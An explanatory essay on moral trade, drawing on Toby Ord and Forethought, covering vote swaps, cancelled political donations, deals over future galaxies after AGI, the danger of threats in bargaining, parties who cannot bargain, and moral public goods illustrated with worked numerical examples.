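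Ord thinks this problem is smallest when the deal covers a short period and the parties trust each other's honest guesses. *Ethics trading* (Kaufman, 2015) describes a real trade of this kind. Kaufman has a vegan friend who misses cheese. Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend eats some cheese. The friend has to take his word for what he would have eaten.

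Trade could also reward bad behaviour. A man who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop making offers in any area where they believe the offers do more harm than good. That would limit the damage, but it would also end the honest trades in that area.

### Vote swaps and cancelled donations

Politicians often trade support for one bill against support for another. Voters tried something similar in the 2000 US presidential election. Some supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, lived in closely contested states and preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. They could use a website to promise to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state promised to vote for Nader. Gore would gain a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader's national total would stay the same. Nader needed more than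 5% of the national vote for his party to qualify for federal funding.

Judge Raymond Fisher (2007) recounts in *Porter v. Bowen* that one site, voteswap2000.com, opened on 26 October and matched 5,041 people. Four days after it opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution, and they shut down the matching service. The owners of a similar site did the same when they heard about the threat. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protected both the sites and the swaps. The following year the court declined to rehear the case, though Judge Kleinfeld (2008) dissented in *Porter v. Jones*.

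By then the election was long over. Nader and another minor candidate, Pat Buchanan, had together won only 3.1% of the vote. Nobody knows how many of the matched voters kept their promises, because the ballot is secret. The website told users that they were relying on a stranger's promise.

Vote swapping has continued in Britain. Cherwell's *Vote swaps* describes Caroline Donnelly, a Labour supporter in Cheltenham, where Labour had no chance. She voted Liberal Democrat, and in exchange her partner voted Labour in Warwick and Leamington, a close contest between Labour and the Conservatives. The website Swap My Vote arranged swaps for the 2024 general election and plans to reopen for the next one. It claimed in an earlier appeal for funds to have reached hundreds of thousands of voters, though not all of them necessarily swapped votes.

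Cancelling out donations has a shorter history. Before the 2012 US election, a site called Repledge invited supporters of both main parties to pledge money and name a charity. If Democrats had pledged $600,000 and Republicans $500,000, $1 million would have gone to charities and the remaining $100,000 to the Democrats. The site closed before making any trades. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the rules, but the commissioners split 3–3 and gave no clear answer. Ord sees no legal obstacle to a similar site for causes that don't involve election contributions, such as gun rights and gun control.

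### Why permitting trade can suit many views

An observer who is unsure whether Victoria or Paul is right about animals can still approve of their deal. It is better than no deal on both views, so if she takes only those views seriously, its expected score is higher whatever her credence in each. She doesn't have to convert one view's units into the other's, because the two gains add up to a gain at any conversion rate.

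The same reasoning supports changing a society's norms so that people see bargaining with moral opponents as honourable and keep the bargains they make. Ord hopes that customs and contract law will develop to support moral trade, as they did for ordinary trade. Changing these norms doesn't commit the society to any one view of animals or guns, and people whose values later change can trade according to their new values.

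Moral trade fits most naturally with views on which results matter, regardless of who brings them about. Other views can favour it too. A virtue ethicist may object that Paul isn't compassionate if he avoids meat only to help the poor. But Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons, and Ord suggests that a few years without meat might make Paul more compassionate. The trade would then change Paul's values, even though it didn't require him to change them.

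Some people will refuse to trade on principle. Someone who regards meat-eating as equivalent to murder may feel that paying people to stop is like paying a ransom. Ord replies that societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison. This shows that a mixed motive need not spoil a good result, though an objector could answer that payment, unlike prison, rewards the wrongdoer.

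A trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. According to Cherwell, Labour and Conservative supporters in Scotland swapped votes to keep out the Scottish National Party, whose supporters would have seen this as a loss. If moral realism is true, a trade could also make the world worse by the correct moral view. Ord thinks this is unlikely to be common because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That may be a reasonable guess about a society with many different views, but the views of Jamaica's planters did not cluster near the truth.

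### Different resources and shared ones

The gains from trade are largest when people want different things. Forethought imagines a future in which most people have common-sense values and are content with a flourishing Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible wherever it can exist. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority.

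Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies and a minority owns 1% of each. The majority cares only about the Milky Way, while the minority values all galaxies equally. The minority gives up its share of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of the other 999. The future improves from 99% to 100% of the best possible by the majority's standards, and from 1% to 99.9% by the minority's. People might also trade because some want resources soon and others don't mind waiting, or because some accept risks that others would give something up to avoid.

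When two groups want the same resources, they may find a use that satisfies both. For example, hedonists care only about bliss, while another group may care mainly about wisdom. If each group controls half the resources and uses them separately, each achieves 50% of what it could with all of them. If they instead create one society that is 90% as blissful as the hedonists' ideal and 90% as wise as the other group's, both achieve 90%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two equal partners can at most double their results this way. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal according to a hundred different views.

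Trade achieves much less when both groups want all of the same resources for incompatible uses. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. If each thought a shared temple was only 40% as good as their own, they would do better to keep half the resources each and build separate temples. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist, even though the two worshippers' values look much more alike.

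This matters most for views on which twice the resources produce twice the value, because people who hold them always want more resources. How much they achieve then depends largely on what they owned before any trade. Forethought guesses very roughly that if one person in 1,000 has the relevant altruistic values, they will make up about 1% of the people who want resources without limit. The rest might want resources for other causes, or for monuments to themselves.

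Some deals are possible only while people are still uncertain about the outcome. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with all the world's resources. Each values having everything at 100, nine tenths at 99, one tenth at 60 and nothing at 0. If they agree in advance that the winner will give the loser a tenth, each has an expected value of 79.5 instead of 50. Once they know who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to agree.

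Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that refusing binding deals until people have reflected at length could waste much expected value. But people who make such deals early may commit before they are wise enough to choose well. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests requiring them to show that they understand the terms, and limiting the share of future resources they can stake. The limit would leave them something if they later discovered that they had traded away what mattered most.

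### Threats

People can also bargain by threatening to make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably wish he had never met her. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what the other person would otherwise have done, which is also what makes counterfactual trust so difficult.

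Views that give harms extra weight are especially vulnerable to threats. Suppose that without bargaining, the future would be worth 50 on Bob's view. With bargaining, people put 99% of resources toward a shared use that he considers 90% as good as his ideal, which is worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. The other 1% goes to carrying out threats. If this does only 1 unit of harm on his view, the total is 88.1, a large improvement. If it does 100 units of harm, the total is −10.9. Bob would be better off without bargaining if the harm exceeded 39.1 units.

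The harm could be this large because Bob thinks suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce. It could also be this large on a view in which the value of good things has an upper limit but bad things count separately and without limit. Once the world is near that upper limit, further trade adds almost no value, but the harm from every threat that someone carries out still counts in full.

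Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them freely. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means some sacrifice, but isn't confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Until a society has that protection, someone who gives great weight to harms has good reason to oppose deciding more of its affairs by bargaining.

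### Bargaining power and absent parties

A person with nothing to offer gets nothing from trade, however good her values are. If Victoria had no spare income, Paul would have no reason to give up meat. A billionaire who shared Victoria's view could buy the cooperation of thousands of people, but so could one with terrible values. The result also depends on what happens if the parties don't agree, as in bargaining between the rival views of one uncertain person. For example, a majority that can ban what a minority values has little need to offer the minority anything.

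The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought notes that people who lack ordinary comforts may trade a claim to distant galaxies for those comforts. Once they are very rich, they may want more galaxies for their own sake, and a small payment would no longer satisfy them.

Animals and future people can't bargain, so they benefit from trade only if somebody who can bargain cares about them, as Victoria cares about animals. This can be enough. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and protecting it is cheap, a minority that cares could pay for the protection. But how much the minority pays depends on how much it cares and how much it owns, which may have little to do with how much is at stake for the beings concerned.

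At the convention that wrote the US Constitution, delegates from the Deep South gave up their demand that laws on trade and shipping require a two-thirds majority. In return, New England delegates accepted the clause that protected slave imports until 1808. Both groups preferred the deal to no deal, but the Africans whom traders shipped to America over the next 20 years had no part in it.

### Goods that many people value slightly

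People who value different things may also share a goal that none of them values enough to pay for alone, such as ending poverty in distant countries. Forethought calls these goals moral public goods, because everyone who wants poverty to end is pleased when it does, whether or not they contributed.

In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a coin is therefore worth only a hundredth of a coin to him, so he keeps it. But if every noble gives one coin, the peasants receive 1,000 coins, which is worth 10 coins to each noble. Each noble would therefore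 vote for a tax on all the nobles.

Forethought applies this reasoning to the distant future. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", an invented name for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values her own copies a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium. If everyone makes copies, each person gets one galaxy that she values at 1. If everyone makes consensium, each gets a million galaxies that she values at a thousandth each, for a total of 1,000.

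In a second example, $100 trillion is available and people also want basic goods such as food and shelter, which matter less to them the more they have. They value a dollar spent on their copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium:

| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
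| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people agree to give up a dollar each, they produce $10 billion of consensium, which is worth as much to each of them as $2 spent on copies. With fewer than 5 billion people, the consensium would be worth less to each person than the dollar she gave up, so they would make none. Forethought concludes that sharing power widely can lead even rather selfish people to spend their money on common goals.

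Each person does best if everyone else contributes and she doesn't. In the million-person example, someone who secretly makes copies gains 1 and loses only 0.001. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove this temptation, but it could easily fail. Even if each person were 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that all million would sign is less than 1 in 20,000.

If only 90% of people have to sign, they are again tempted not to, because most can expect the contract to succeed or fail without them. Forethought models a population of 100 million in which each person who signs would pay $1 if the contract took effect and receive something worth $900 to them. In this model, the chance of getting enough signatures is about 0.001%. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people for the common goals they vote for, though this forces some to pay for things they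 don't want.

Spreading power among more people doesn't always help. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do. If that continues, acting together won't increase how much they give. And if each person wants only a fixed amount for herself, a single ruler may leave more for common goals, because she has only her own wants to satisfy first.

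People may also prefer a narrower goal. Someone who values benefits to her own nation a hundred times as much as consensium would rather join a billion fellow citizens in funding those benefits than join 10 billion people worldwide in funding consensium, because 100 × 1 billion is ten times 10 billion. The shared goal could even be bad. Forethought mentions that people might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

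If people do act together, which value they share may matter more than how strongly they hold it. In the million-person example, doubling everyone's concern for consensium wouldn't change how they used their galaxies, because they would already be using all of them for it. If their shared goal were punishment instead, they could likewise use every galaxy for that, even though each person cared about it only slightly.
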